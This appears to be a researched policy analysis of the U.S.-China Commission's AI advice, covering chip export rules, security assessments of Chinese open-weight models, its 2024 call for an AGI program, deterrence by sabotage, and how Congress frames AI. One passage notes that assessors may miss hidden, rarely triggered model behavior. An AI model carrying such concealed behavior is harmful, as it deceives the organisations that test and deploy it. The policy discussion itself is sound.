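That month, Kuiken told Reuters that a national data strategy was the commission's most important recommendation, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), an article on the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网). The November report then gave the subject a chapter. Congressional staff who followed the hearings had more than six months' notice of the proposal.

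### What a mandate on China leaves out

The law directs the commission to examine the national security implications of trade and economic relations with China. That covers a good deal of AI policy, including chip exports, American investment in Chinese AI companies and American businesses' use of Chinese models. This mandate gives the commission little reason to examine whether an American company's model is safe or who should pay for any damage it causes.

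The restriction matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. By August 2026 the Trump administration had a voluntary program to review AI models for safety. According to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), the program apparently excluded open-weight models, which would include American models such as Meta's as well as Chinese ones. The commission's 2026 report proposed security assessments for the Chinese models. A dangerous flaw in an American model could do as much harm at a power company, but it falls outside the commission's subject.

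The mandate does, however, let the commission recommend almost any domestic policy that it can connect to competition with China. In 2024 it called for the AGI program, and in 2025 it proposed a national goal for quantum computing by 2030 and loan guarantees for biotechnology factories. It could in principle justify stricter security rules for American AI developers on the grounds that Chinese spies might steal a dangerous model. It would have more trouble justifying rules against, for example, an AI system that treated job applicants unfairly.

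### Renting chips instead of selling them

In 2025 the commission's main advice on AI concerned the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports. In its *Recommendations*, the commission asked Congress to have the bureau require tracking technology for export-controlled chips so that it could detect smuggling. The commission also recommended giving the bureau its own intelligence unit and a program to reward whistleblowers.

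For some exports to China, the bureau applies a "presumption of denial," which means it expects to refuse a license but an applicant can still try to persuade it to grant one. The commission also wanted to replace this with a "policy of denial." That change could have had large effects, because it would have left officials much less room to make exceptions.

The most original proposal was to move from a "sell" model to a "rent" model. Chinese customers could not buy powerful chips, but they could use them through a cloud service unless the government had banned the chips from export altogether. The bureau would decide how powerful a chip had to be for the rule to apply, and adjust the threshold as technology improved. Cloud companies would have to verify their customers' identities and report suspected military use or espionage.

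The argument for renting is that a cloud company can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, whereas a buyer keeps a chip for good. The argument against it is that renting still gives Chinese AI developers the computing power they need. A cloud company may also struggle to tell whether a customer is training a commercial or a military model.

The government later chose a stricter rule on remote access than the commission had recommended. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department moved to block Chinese AI firms and other restricted entities from using advanced American chips remotely, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The commission had also wanted the government to control remote access, but it had proposed a license exception that would let approved Chinese customers rent the chips. The rule is therefore close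 to the opposite of the commission's advice and should not be counted as an adopted recommendation.

The government was more permissive on direct sales than the commission wanted. It approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a House committee's figures in CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Some of the approved buyers were on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military.

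The commission's staff have doubts about how much chip controls can achieve. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from March, distinguishes a "digital loop," in which developers use advanced chips to train leading models, from a "physical loop," in which factories use AI and generate new data in the process. Export controls mainly affect the digital loop. Using open models takes less computing power than training leading ones, so Chinese manufacturers can keep accumulating data without the best chips. The controls may still be useful, but this limit helps explain why the commission turned to data and models in 2026.

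### The November 2026 report

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made 30 recommendations in its report of November 18, 2026, up from 28 the year before, and marked ten of them as key. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, noted a shift away from manufacturing, energy and space toward data, AI, India and undersea competition. The Commission labeled its chapter on the AI industry "Part One," so it evidently plans to continue the study.

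The commission thinks Chinese open-weight models could create data and cybersecurity risks when Americans use them. It proposed independent security assessments and time-limited permission for designated uses involving critical infrastructure, national security or sensitive personal data. It also wanted companies to disclose more about where their models come from. Two days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second House committee published their own warning about Chinese models.

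Regulating particular uses is more practical than stopping downloads, because anyone can copy a model once it is online. The government also already supervises most power companies and defense contractors. An expiry date makes sense because developers keep releasing new versions. Disclosure may matter even more, since an American company can modify a Chinese model and sell it under another name, leaving customers unaware of its origin.

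Testing is the weak point, because an assessor can check whether a model writes insecure code or gives censored answers but may miss behavior that a developer has hidden so that it appears only rarely. Passing an assessment could then give a hospital or utility too much confidence in the model. Users who run a downloaded model on American computers do avoid the risk of sending their data to a company in China.

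The commission reported in its November 10 bulletin that China had proposed rules to limit exports of its most advanced AI models. If those rules also cover free downloads, American companies would have fewer new Chinese models to assess, though they could keep using the ones they already have.

**Chip exports.** The commission wants Congress to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law on sensitive exports. The amendment would require a company to show, before selling advanced AI chips to China, that the sale would not displace manufacturing or AI capacity that the United States needs. Making an AI chip requires an advanced silicon wafer, very fast memory and specialized packaging that joins the parts together. Factories can produce only a limited amount of each, so a chip made for China may leave less capacity for an American customer.

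The idea resembles the earlier GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips. The Senate included the act in the version of the fiscal 2026 NDAA it passed in October 2025, but House and Senate negotiators removed it that December. The commission's test applies earlier in production, to wafers, memory and packaging, but it would probably meet the same opposition from chip companies that want to sell to China.

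The displacement test could be difficult or very easy to pass, depending on how officials applied it. Chip designers such as Nvidia buy manufacturing capacity from other companies, and predicting what else those factories would have made takes a lot of guesswork. The test also measures scarcity rather than danger, so a sale to a buyer working for the Chinese military could pass if factories had spare capacity. Other export rules would still have to stop that sale.

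The commission proposed a national data initiative that would coordinate how federal agencies manage data and treat it as an economic asset. It also proposed that companies get people's active consent to use their personal data. Data brokers, which buy and sell personal information, would need consent to sell or share it. They could not send sensitive data to anyone under the jurisdiction of China or another foreign adversary, even with consent.

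That last part builds on a 2024 law that already stops data brokers from selling sensitive personal data to foreign adversaries and companies they control. A general consent rule would be a much bigger step, because Congress has argued over a national privacy law for years without passing one. The commission has paired this disputed domestic reform with a popular measure on China, perhaps hoping that the China measure will win support for the consent rule.

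The data proposal's two aims also conflict somewhat, because using more data as an economic asset would help American AI companies, but requiring consent would limit what they could collect. The aims are compatible if the initiative concentrates on government and industrial data, where the commission's staff think China has its advantage.

### What has become law

In *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, a summary of the 2024 report, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg observed that Congress often does not act on the commission's advice. This is a practitioner's judgment, not a count of the recommendations Congress has acted on. The commission's online database sorts recommendations by topic, type and date, but does not grade them the way CSC 2.0 grades the Solarium Commission's proposals each year.

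A standing commission's success rate would be hard to calculate. The last three reports contain a total of 90 recommendations. A proposal that appears in two reports would count as two failures until Congress enacts it, and possibly as two successes afterward. Tama's two-year limit also suits such a commission poorly, because members can keep pressing for a measure for a decade.

| Report | Recommendations | Advice on AI and chips | Related action by early December 2026 |
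|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 32 | The AGI program; an office to restrict American investment in Chinese technology | Limits on such investment enacted in the fiscal 2026 NDAA |
| 2025 | 28 | Track exported chips; rent powerful chips instead of selling them; refuse more export licenses | Chip bills proposed for the fiscal 2027 NDAA; Commerce Department rule against remote access by Chinese AI firms |
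| 2026 | 30 | Assess Chinese open-weight models; test whether chip exports displace American needs; start a data initiative | Too recent to judge |

Of the commission's recent AI recommendations, the one on investment in China most closely matches a law Congress passed. The fiscal 2026 NDAA, enacted in December 2025, restricted American investment in Chinese companies working on AI, chips and certain other technologies. The commission had asked for an executive-branch office to oversee such investment. But President Biden had ordered similar restrictions in August 2023, and Senators John Cornyn and Bob Casey had proposed a screening system in 2021. The commission deserves at most a small share of the credit because it supported a policy that others had already advanced.

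Its chip-tracking proposal has a similar history. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require ways of verifying where exported chips are, in May 2025, six months before the commission recommended tracking. In July 2026 legislators moved to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the fiscal 2027 NDAA (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The bills under discussion were Cotton's, the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress review some chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment from allied countries.

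If the Chip Security Act becomes law, the commission will have helped mainly by endorsing it. Tama found that national security commissions usually contribute this way, and an endorsement can help a sponsor who needs votes from the other party. The commission's 2025 recommendation describes what a chip law should do but, unlike the NSCAI's recommendation for the Pentagon's steering committee, includes no statutory text to compare with the bill.

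The commission campaigns for its proposals. Its website lists seven media appearances by its members between October 21 and December 3, 2026, and Kuiken took part in all of them. One was about a scandal at Nvidia that was in the news the week before the report came out. A standing commission is well placed to take advantage of such an event because its members and staff are still at work. In the most recent appearance, Kuiken and Miller were still arguing for tighter chip controls.

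### Bipartisan and hawkish

Supporters value the commission because members chosen by rival party leaders keep agreeing. In *Opening Statement of Chair Reva Price*, Price (2025) welcomed the 2025 report as "once again, a unanimous report" and said that it reflected a commitment to a bipartisan approach. Supporters can also point to the public hearings, where anyone can check what witnesses told members, and to how long the commission has studied AI. It held a hearing on China's pursuit of AI in June 2019, when the NSCAI had barely started work, and it was still studying the subject five years after the NSCAI closed.

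The commission's critics think its conclusions follow from the way Congress set it up. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described the commission's stance as "generally hardline" in its summaries of the 2024 and 2025 reports (*Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*). Congress asks the commission every year for the security implications of trade with China, and a member who concluded that some risk was small would have little to recommend. Nobody on the commission is responsible for estimating how much a new restriction would hurt American companies or researchers.

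Unanimity is weaker evidence of balance than Price suggests. Leaders of both parties now favor a tough policy toward China, so they can choose members from opposite parties who already agree on the main question. The commission has had dissenters. William Reinsch, who then led a trade association, voted against its first annual report in 2002 because he thought it exaggerated the danger from China. The recent unanimous votes may reflect stronger evidence, a change in how leaders choose members, or both.

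Calling the commission hawkish oversimplifies its advice. The rent proposal would have given Chinese companies more access to American chips than the Commerce Department now allows, and a reliable advocate of export controls would not have published the staff paper on their limits. But both documents recommend doing more to compete with China, and neither makes the case for cooperation on AI safety.

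The commission's reputation limits what it can learn. In July 2026 Schriver and Kuiken led its first official trip to China since 2019, visiting Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai. The delegation discussed AI and other subjects with Chinese officials, think tanks and companies, and with American diplomats. Schriver said in USCC's *U.S.-China Commission Returns from Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026) that the delegation had gone to test its analysis and welcomed disagreement. But it could not get many of the meetings it wanted, including with some leading technology companies, and Kuiken called that "itself a data point."

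The refusal is ambiguous, because a company with nothing to hide might also have declined to meet the commission. Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology whom Guancha quoted, said Beijing regards the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder. The commission's reports have called for more scrutiny of China's technology, so an executive who spoke frankly to its members would take a risk for little benefit. Without such meetings, the commission has to rely more on documents, outside experts and American sources, which makes it harder to discover when its picture of Chinese AI is wrong. Kuiken said the members hope to return at least once a year.

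## The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project-style program to build AGI

The US-China Commission put AGI at the top of its November 2024 report to Congress, calling for a government program like the Manhattan Project to build it before China could. Two years later, Congress had not created the program, although it had told the Pentagon to start planning for AGI. The president had launched a different AI project, which he too compared to the Manhattan Project.

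### What the commission asked for

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission listed this first among its ten key recommendations, out of 32 in all. The original Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort, run by the Army with help from large companies, that built the first atomic bombs.

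The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. Congress normally funds agencies one year at a time. Data centers take years to pay for themselves, so a company deciding whether to build one can't rely on a customer whose budget might disappear next October.

The commission also wanted the secretary of defense to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority the Pentagon can give an order. The rating is part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which is based on the Defense Production Act of 1950. A company that receives a rated order generally has to accept it, fill it ahead of ordinary commercial orders, and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. Most rated military orders carry a lower rating, DO, and DX orders go ahead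 of them. In 2007 the Pentagon used DX to speed up production of mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq.

A DX rating could have put a government AGI project ahead of other buyers of Nvidia's chips or electrical transformers. But it would not have increased the supply, so someone else would have waited, perhaps an American AI company or a shipyard. The rating also loses much of its value if officials use it widely, because one DX order has no priority over another. It could have been used widely here because nearly everything in a data center could count as part of an AI ecosystem.

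The commission's definition of AGI would have made it hard to tell when the program had succeeded. The commission described AGI as at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, then added that it "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." A system that matched an ordinary office worker at everything would meet the first standard but not the second.

The recommendation specified no budget or agency to run the program, and the members attached no draft bill. They also included nothing about testing an AGI system, keeping it under control or protecting it from theft.

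### Where the idea came from

The commission based the relevant chapter of its report partly on a hearing on February 1, 2024. The commission's transcript, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), lists nine witnesses on three panels. The panels covered Chinese information technology in American networks, China's military use of AI and quantum technology, and commercial fields such as biotechnology and batteries, but none was about AGI.

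Commissioner Jacob Helberg, who co-chaired the hearing, argued that the United States had to dominate technology rather than merely keep up. He reasoned that China has four times as many people, so if its workers became as productive as Americans, it could have four times the economy and perhaps four times the military. "And so parity means the West is losing," he said in his prepared statement.

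The AGI proposal came from Michael Kuiken, who told Axios (2025) what he had said to his fellow commissioners "when I put this idea on the table." Kuiken is not among the commissioners listed in the February transcript, but he is on the list that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2024) printed for its May 23 hearing. He apparently joined after the February hearing, on which the chapter relies, and this may help explain why the chapter contains so little support for the program.

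All 12 members voted to approve the report, but they were voting on the whole document, which ran to almost 800 pages and covered subjects from Taiwan to unsafe toys. The vote therefore shows only that no member objected to the AGI program strongly enough to reject the entire report. The members also agreed to list the program among their ten most important recommendations, which is somewhat better evidence of support.

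### The evidence that China was racing

The recommendation appears in the commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter with about 27 pages on AI. According to the chapter, China's government set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030. State-led investment in semiconductors had exceeded $150 billion in ten years, and officials planned to increase the country's computing power by half between 2023 and 2025. The share of the world's very best AI researchers who worked in China rose from under 3 percent in 2019 to 12 percent in 2022.

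The same pages contain plenty of evidence that China was behind. The commission judged that the United States led in most of the ingredients of AI, including advanced chips, computing power and models. Alibaba's chairman said in April 2024 that Chinese companies trailed American ones by at least two years. Censorship also held Chinese companies back, because regulators made them test their chatbots with at least 20,000 questions to check that the answers were politically safe.

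None of this is evidence of a race to AGI in particular. A government can spend heavily on chips, factory software and military drones without trying to build a system that outperforms people at everything.

Helberg made the stronger claim to a reporter when the report came out. "China is racing towards AGI," he said, according to Tong's Reuters article, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. He cited no evidence in the article. Tong also identified him as a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the government. That job gave him a possible interest in federal AI spending, though it doesn't show that he was wrong about China.

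Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covers AI, compared Helberg's claim with the report on the day it was published. He found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages making the recommendation. He also pointed out that the targets in China's 2017 plan were close to ordinary market forecasts for the AI industry, which suggested an industrial policy more than an attempt to build a revolutionary machine. He was reminded of the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States, although it turned out to have only four.

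Lovely listed technical mistakes as well, and several are easy to confirm. The commission referred to "ChatGPT-3," a product that never existed, and called OpenAI "a closed model," although OpenAI is a company. A specialist reading the draft would have caught both. (Lovely made a slip of his own. He gave the whole report 344 endnotes, but this one chapter has more than 600.)

The mistakes are embarrassing, but they have little bearing on whether AGI matters or whether China wants it. One reader who shared Lovely's worry about a race made this point, and added that a public plan from 2017 could not show what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024. Lovely answered that the commission's failure to find evidence was itself fairly convincing. His answer is reasonable, since the members had heard from 59 witnesses that year and the intelligence agencies had briefed them. However, the commission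 puts some of what it learns in those briefings into a classified annex, so it may have had evidence it could not print.

Chinese secrecy makes the question even harder. Jacob Stokes, a witness at the February hearing, cautioned in CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024) that China's military uses of AI were "still shrouded in secrecy."

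Better evidence for Helberg's claim existed outside the report. More than a year earlier, Hannas (2023), a research professor at Georgetown University, had testified to a House subcommittee about China's progress toward AGI. In *Managing the dual challenges of Chinese technology appropriation*, he said the subject had fascinated and terrified him for decades. The Chinese company DeepSeek also openly describes AGI as its goal. However, when the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit, asked Selena Xu, who studies Chinese technology, about the most powerful misconceptions about AI in China, she named the idea that the United States and China are racing to AGI.

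Both views could be right, because Chinese companies can pursue AGI without their government organizing a national race. To justify the comparison with the Manhattan Project, the commission needed to show that the Chinese government was organizing such a race, and it did not do so publicly.

### The case for building it anyway

Kuiken's argument does not depend on proof that China is racing to build AGI. "Being the first mover on artificial general intelligence is critical," he said at an event for the report, according to The Washington Times (2024). He thought the United States would be at a permanent strategic disadvantage if China got there first. On this view, AGI might let whoever has it design weapons, break into networks and run an economy better than any rival, and then use those advantages to stay ahead. If the disadvantage would be permanent and American intelligence might not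 warn of it in time, it makes sense to start a U.S. program without waiting for proof.

He told Axios that Americans should always expect to be surprised by how advanced China is. Two months after the report, DeepSeek released a model that came much closer to the best American systems than most people had expected. Kuiken and his colleague Randall Schriver both reasonably treated this as support for acting quickly. But while the release was evidence of how capable a Chinese company had become, it revealed little about the government's plans.

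In May 2025, Kuiken said he assumed that China's "best is behind the curtain" and that Americans should assume so "at all times" (The Washington Times, 2025). The problem with always assuming this is that no discovery could count against it. A disappointing Chinese model would be no reason to relax, because a better one would be presumed hidden. American officials who believed in the missile gap could have reasoned in the same way.

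Security is a stronger argument for a government program than the ones the commissioners emphasized. The same Washington Times article described a study by the company Gladstone AI, which concluded that Chinese spies had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI lab. If that is correct, a private American lead may be worth little, since China could copy the results. A government program could require guarded buildings, background checks and isolated computers. A secure lead might also give the United States time to test a dangerous system before using it. But the commission did not ask for any of this, and a program that raced ahead with the labs' existing security could let spies steal more advanced technology.

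Axios asked the commissioners about the risk of people losing control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government, and that there were "definitely risks along the way." His reply addresses who should own AGI but not the possibility that the owner might be unable to control it, in which case it would matter much less which government had paid for it. Schriver said he would be more concerned if Americans were complacent while China surged ahead.

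The program Kuiken had in mind was also much smaller than its name suggests. He estimated that it would cost $10 billion to $30 billion over several years. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) calculated that the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of the country's annual economic output, equivalent to roughly $100 billion a year today. They also noted that training a single leading model might cost $100 billion by 2027. Kuiken's budget might have helped pay for data centers or security, but it would not have given the government a commanding position in an industry spending at that rate.

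### Manhattan or Apollo

Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at the research organization RAND, and Craig Martell, the first head of the Pentagon office that replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, agreed with the commission that the United States should lead in AGI. But they thought the Manhattan Project was the wrong model because it was a secret military effort to produce one weapon, while AI has thousands of uses. They expected the country that applied AI most widely to win. They preferred the model of the Apollo moon program, a public, civilian effort of about the same relative cost.

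Their main worry about secrecy was that it would erode public trust. By their count, nuclear power had caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet its association with the bomb and with invisible radiation turned people against it and slowed its spread. They feared that a secret military AGI project would do the same to AI. They also thought that a contest to build the biggest machines might favor China, which planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding electricity supply five times as fast as the United States.

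The proposed Apollo-style program would pay for safety research, education, new sources of energy and technical approaches that companies were neglecting. It would also include diplomacy with China to keep the competition from becoming dangerous. This plan is more complete than the commission's, but it covers so much that it could lose focus. Helping a whole society adopt AI has no endpoint as clear as Apollo's, which was to land a man on the moon and bring him back.

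Kuiken might not have seen much of a conflict. When he explained the proposal to Axios, he cited both Apollo and the Manhattan Project as examples of the government hiring companies to reach a national goal. If he meant only that, comparing the program to Apollo alone would have made the point and caused less alarm in Beijing.

The commission's chapter raises another doubt about a state-led program. It includes an assessment that most of China's government investment funds for strategic technology fall short of their goals because of bureaucracy, poor management and a lack of market discipline. Ngor Luong, who testified about Chinese investment in AI at the February hearing, made the assessment with two colleagues. American officials might have run their program better, especially if they had left the work to companies, but the commission didn't discuss the risk of similar failures.

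### The sabotage objection

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, made the most serious strategic criticism of the proposal. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI developers. The objection to a race was surprising from Schmidt, the NSCAI's former chair, because Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists him among the people who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about competition with China.

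The three authors were concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. The second half of the commission's definition of AGI comes close to this. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A country that built superintelligence first might be able to dominate every other country, for example by disabling their nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, everyone might suffer.
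2. Its rivals would therefore face a mortal threat whether the project succeeded or went wrong, and they would have a strong reason to stop it beforehand.
3. They would probably know about it. The largest AI data centers are visible from space, and spies can get into companies. American AI labs also depend on many researchers who are Chinese citizens.
4. They would have ways to interfere. They could start with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, and finally to missiles.
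5. An open bid for dominance would therefore be likely to end in sabotage or a dangerous escalation before it produced the advantage that justified it.

"Superintelligence Strategy" described a form of deterrence that might soon exist and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If each side knows that the other can sabotage a reckless AI project, neither has much reason to start one. The paper said it was not urging anyone to attack a data center. It recommended that governments make this deterrence more stable, for example by agreeing on what would provoke a response and by building large data centers away from cities.

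"Superintelligence Strategy" directly criticized the commission's proposal, describing a project in the American desert that China could watch by satellite. The commission had proposed something milder, a set of contracts with several companies that could have used data centers all over the country. But the objection does not depend on the project's location, because by making "racing to and acquiring" AGI the official purpose, the commission would have told China in writing that the United States intended to get there first.

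The argument has weak points. During the Cold War a missile launch was unmistakable, and both sides knew what it meant. Progress in AI is more gradual, and some of it comes from software improvements that satellites cannot detect, so a rival might not know when to act. Sabotage may also only delay the work, because developers can keep copies of their models and spread the work over many sites. And an attack on American soil could start a war between nuclear powers. Chinese leaders might decide that the risk was too great, particularly if they doubted that AGI was close. If American officials expected them to decide this, the threat of sabotage would not be much of a deterrent.

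Another reply is that the government program would have changed little, because American companies were already trying to build AGI and China would have about the same reason to sabotage a private project as a public one. Kuiken made this argument in May 2025, when he dismissed people in Washington who feared setting off an arms race. "There basically is one going on right now," he said.

Kuiken's reply is convincing against the claim that the program would start a race, but less convincing against Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who worried about what happens when a race nears its end. A company trying to build AGI may be after profit, and its government can regulate it. If the government and the Pentagon adopt the same goal, a rival has more reason to see a threat.

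### What Congress and the White House did

In February 2025 commissioners were still promoting the report to legislators and administration officials, and Axios expected more activity on specific bills. No bill to create the program appears to have followed. The commission had left the design to the executive branch, so a member of Congress who liked the idea would have had to work out the agency, budget and legal powers. The NSCAI, by contrast, had drafted bill text for sponsors to use.

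At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, took up the commission's premise, saying that China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI," according to a transcript from the U.S. Congress (2025). However, the bill he was promoting would have stopped the federal government from using Chinese and Russian AI models, which costs far less than a program to build AGI.

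Congress addressed AGI in the fiscal 2026 NDAA, enacted in December 2025, by ordering the Pentagon to set up the AI Futures Steering Committee. The committee is to study how AI might develop toward AGI, what rival countries are doing, and how the military could adopt such systems while ensuring that people can override them. Its instructions cover some questions about control that the commission left out.

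President Trump had announced a larger effort a few weeks earlier. In an executive order of November 24, 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, he directed the Department of Energy to combine the government's scientific data with the supercomputers at its national laboratories. Researchers would use the system to train AI models for science and automate experiments in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and new materials. He described the effort as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project."

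| | The commission's program | AI Futures Steering Committee | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Acquire AGI before China does | Plan for advanced AI, including AGI | Speed up scientific research with AI |
| Legal basis | None; Congress did not act | Fiscal 2026 NDAA | Executive order |
| In charge | Left to the executive branch | Senior Pentagon officials | Department of Energy |
| Money | $10 billion to $30 billion, by Kuiken's later estimate | No dedicated budget | Depends on what Congress appropriates |
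| Role of companies | Multiyear contracts and priority for supplies | Advice at most | Partnerships with the national laboratories |

The Genesis Mission is weak evidence that the commission partly succeeded. President Trump compared it to the Manhattan Project a year after the commission made the same comparison, but the two efforts have different goals, and his order neither made AGI a goal nor gave AI equipment a DX rating. The shared comparison also does little to show that the idea came from the commission. Several of the Energy Department's laboratories, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, grew out of the Manhattan Project, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright had been calling AI the next Manhattan Project for months. The phrase is too common to show influence in the way that the NSCAI's distinctive draft wording did.

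The recommendation is slightly more likely to have influenced the steering committee for AI futures, which Congress created a year after its own commission put AGI first on its list of recommendations. But by then the heads of the largest AI companies were talking about AGI frequently, and members of Congress could have picked up the subject from them.

Tracing a single recommendation gives firmer evidence of failure than of success. Congress did not create the program, but it is much harder to tell whether the proposal made officials more willing to plan for AGI. One case also cannot show how the commission's advice usually fares, and this one is atypical because it was the most ambitious proposal the commission had made on AI and among the least detailed.

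### After 2024

None of the commission's main public proposals on AI in 2025 or 2026 repeated the call for an AGI program, though its members may have returned to the subject in their classified 2025 recommendation on technology competition. The commission could have made the proposal every year but seems to have dropped it quickly, which suggests that its members had either lost interest or concluded that Congress had lost interest.

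Late in 2026, leaders of two companies that would have been obvious contractors for the program began calling for limits on the most advanced AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

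These proposals don't show that the race is over. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones, and Kuiken could fairly say that China might catch up while it was in force.

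The commission assumed that the companies needed money, chips and electricity to go faster. It made no provision for a contractor that wanted to slow down. A company generally cannot delay a DX-rated order to allow more time for safety work, so a program on the commission's terms could have made a pause like Anthropic's harder to arrange.

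## Whether commissions changed how Congress talks about AI

A commission can influence Congress by changing how legislators describe a subject, even if they never enact its proposals. Political scientists call this framing, which means presenting a subject as a particular kind of problem. This section examines whether commissions led Congress to treat AI mainly as a contest with China and to put safety, labor and civil rights second. Published studies partly support the idea that Congress talks about AI this way, but there is much less evidence that commissions are the reason.

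### What researchers have counted

The best early evidence comes from Twitter. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to find posts about innovation, ethics or international competition, and a post could count under more than one heading. Innovation came up in 417 posts and ethics in 413, but competition in only 187, or 13 percent. The shares of AI posts about competition and ethics both started near zero, but competition grew to about a quarter and ethics to about half.

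These figures count against the claim. The NSCAI published its first substantive judgments in November 2019, a month before Schiff's data end, so its conclusions can't explain the growth in talk about competition. Legislators also became much more interested in ethics in the same years that they created the commission and chose its members. But the sample is small, with fewer than ten posts a week from all of Congress, and it ends before the commission's final report. Schiff thought it plausible that talk of geopolitics had increased since the sample ended.

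Schiff also tested whether members of Congress were following the public's lead. In weeks when the public posted unusually often about AI, members posted roughly 22 percent more about it than normal. He found no such link for posts about competition and suggested that members might rely on military and foreign policy experts for that subject. Commissions could be among those experts, but he did not test their influence.

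The most detailed study of hearings is Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). She identified recurring themes in about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. One theme, which she called "AI nationalism", was the belief that American AI companies advance the country's values and interests. It came up even in a hearing on election deepfakes, where the head of a detection company warned senators against copying China's approach to regulation.

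Leach attributes this way of talking to technology executives, whose arguments senators then repeated, and not to a commission. She reports examples rather than counts, so her method can't show how often nationalism came up compared with safety. The hearings were officially about how to oversee AI, so safety did come up.

Laws about AI differ in focus from speeches about it. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam, 2025) examined 147 AI-related laws and parts of laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 came from NDAAs, and the use of AI they covered most often was in the military and public safety. Their second article for the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University, found that security was the risk these texts addressed most often, followed by reliability and safety. Most of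 the texts ordered studies, supported research or brought officials together, and few set requirements for AI systems.

The 147 texts are good evidence that AI law has mostly been defense law, but weaker evidence about what members care about. Because the NDAA passes every year and most other bills don't pass, Congress could have produced the same texts even if members had talked constantly about workers' rights.

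Labor has received little attention in other countries too. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments. Even in 2026, fewer than 1 percent of speeches concerned AI and work. When speakers proposed a response, 55 percent of the proposals were for investment and wider use of AI, 22 percent for regulation or limits, 21 percent for training, and 2 percent for compensating workers. These figures combine all 33 parliaments, so they do not describe Congress specifically. But Congress was the only legislature the NSCAI advised, and legislators elsewhere also gave labor a lower priority.

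American policy documents may not be mainly about competition either. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) maps how concepts such as safety connect to other ideas in official texts from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025. It finds that the American texts treat AI mainly as a system to improve through markets. This is closer to Schiff's innovation category than to his competition category, although the study covers government policy in general, not speech in Congress.

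Commissions may have given members of Congress a common way of describing AI, but the members still disagree about it. For *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, a reporter at the news site NOTUS sorted about 255 members by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans seemed positive about AI, and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats seemed critical. The reporter called the method subjective, and an early version counted a dozen more Democrats as critical until their staff objected.

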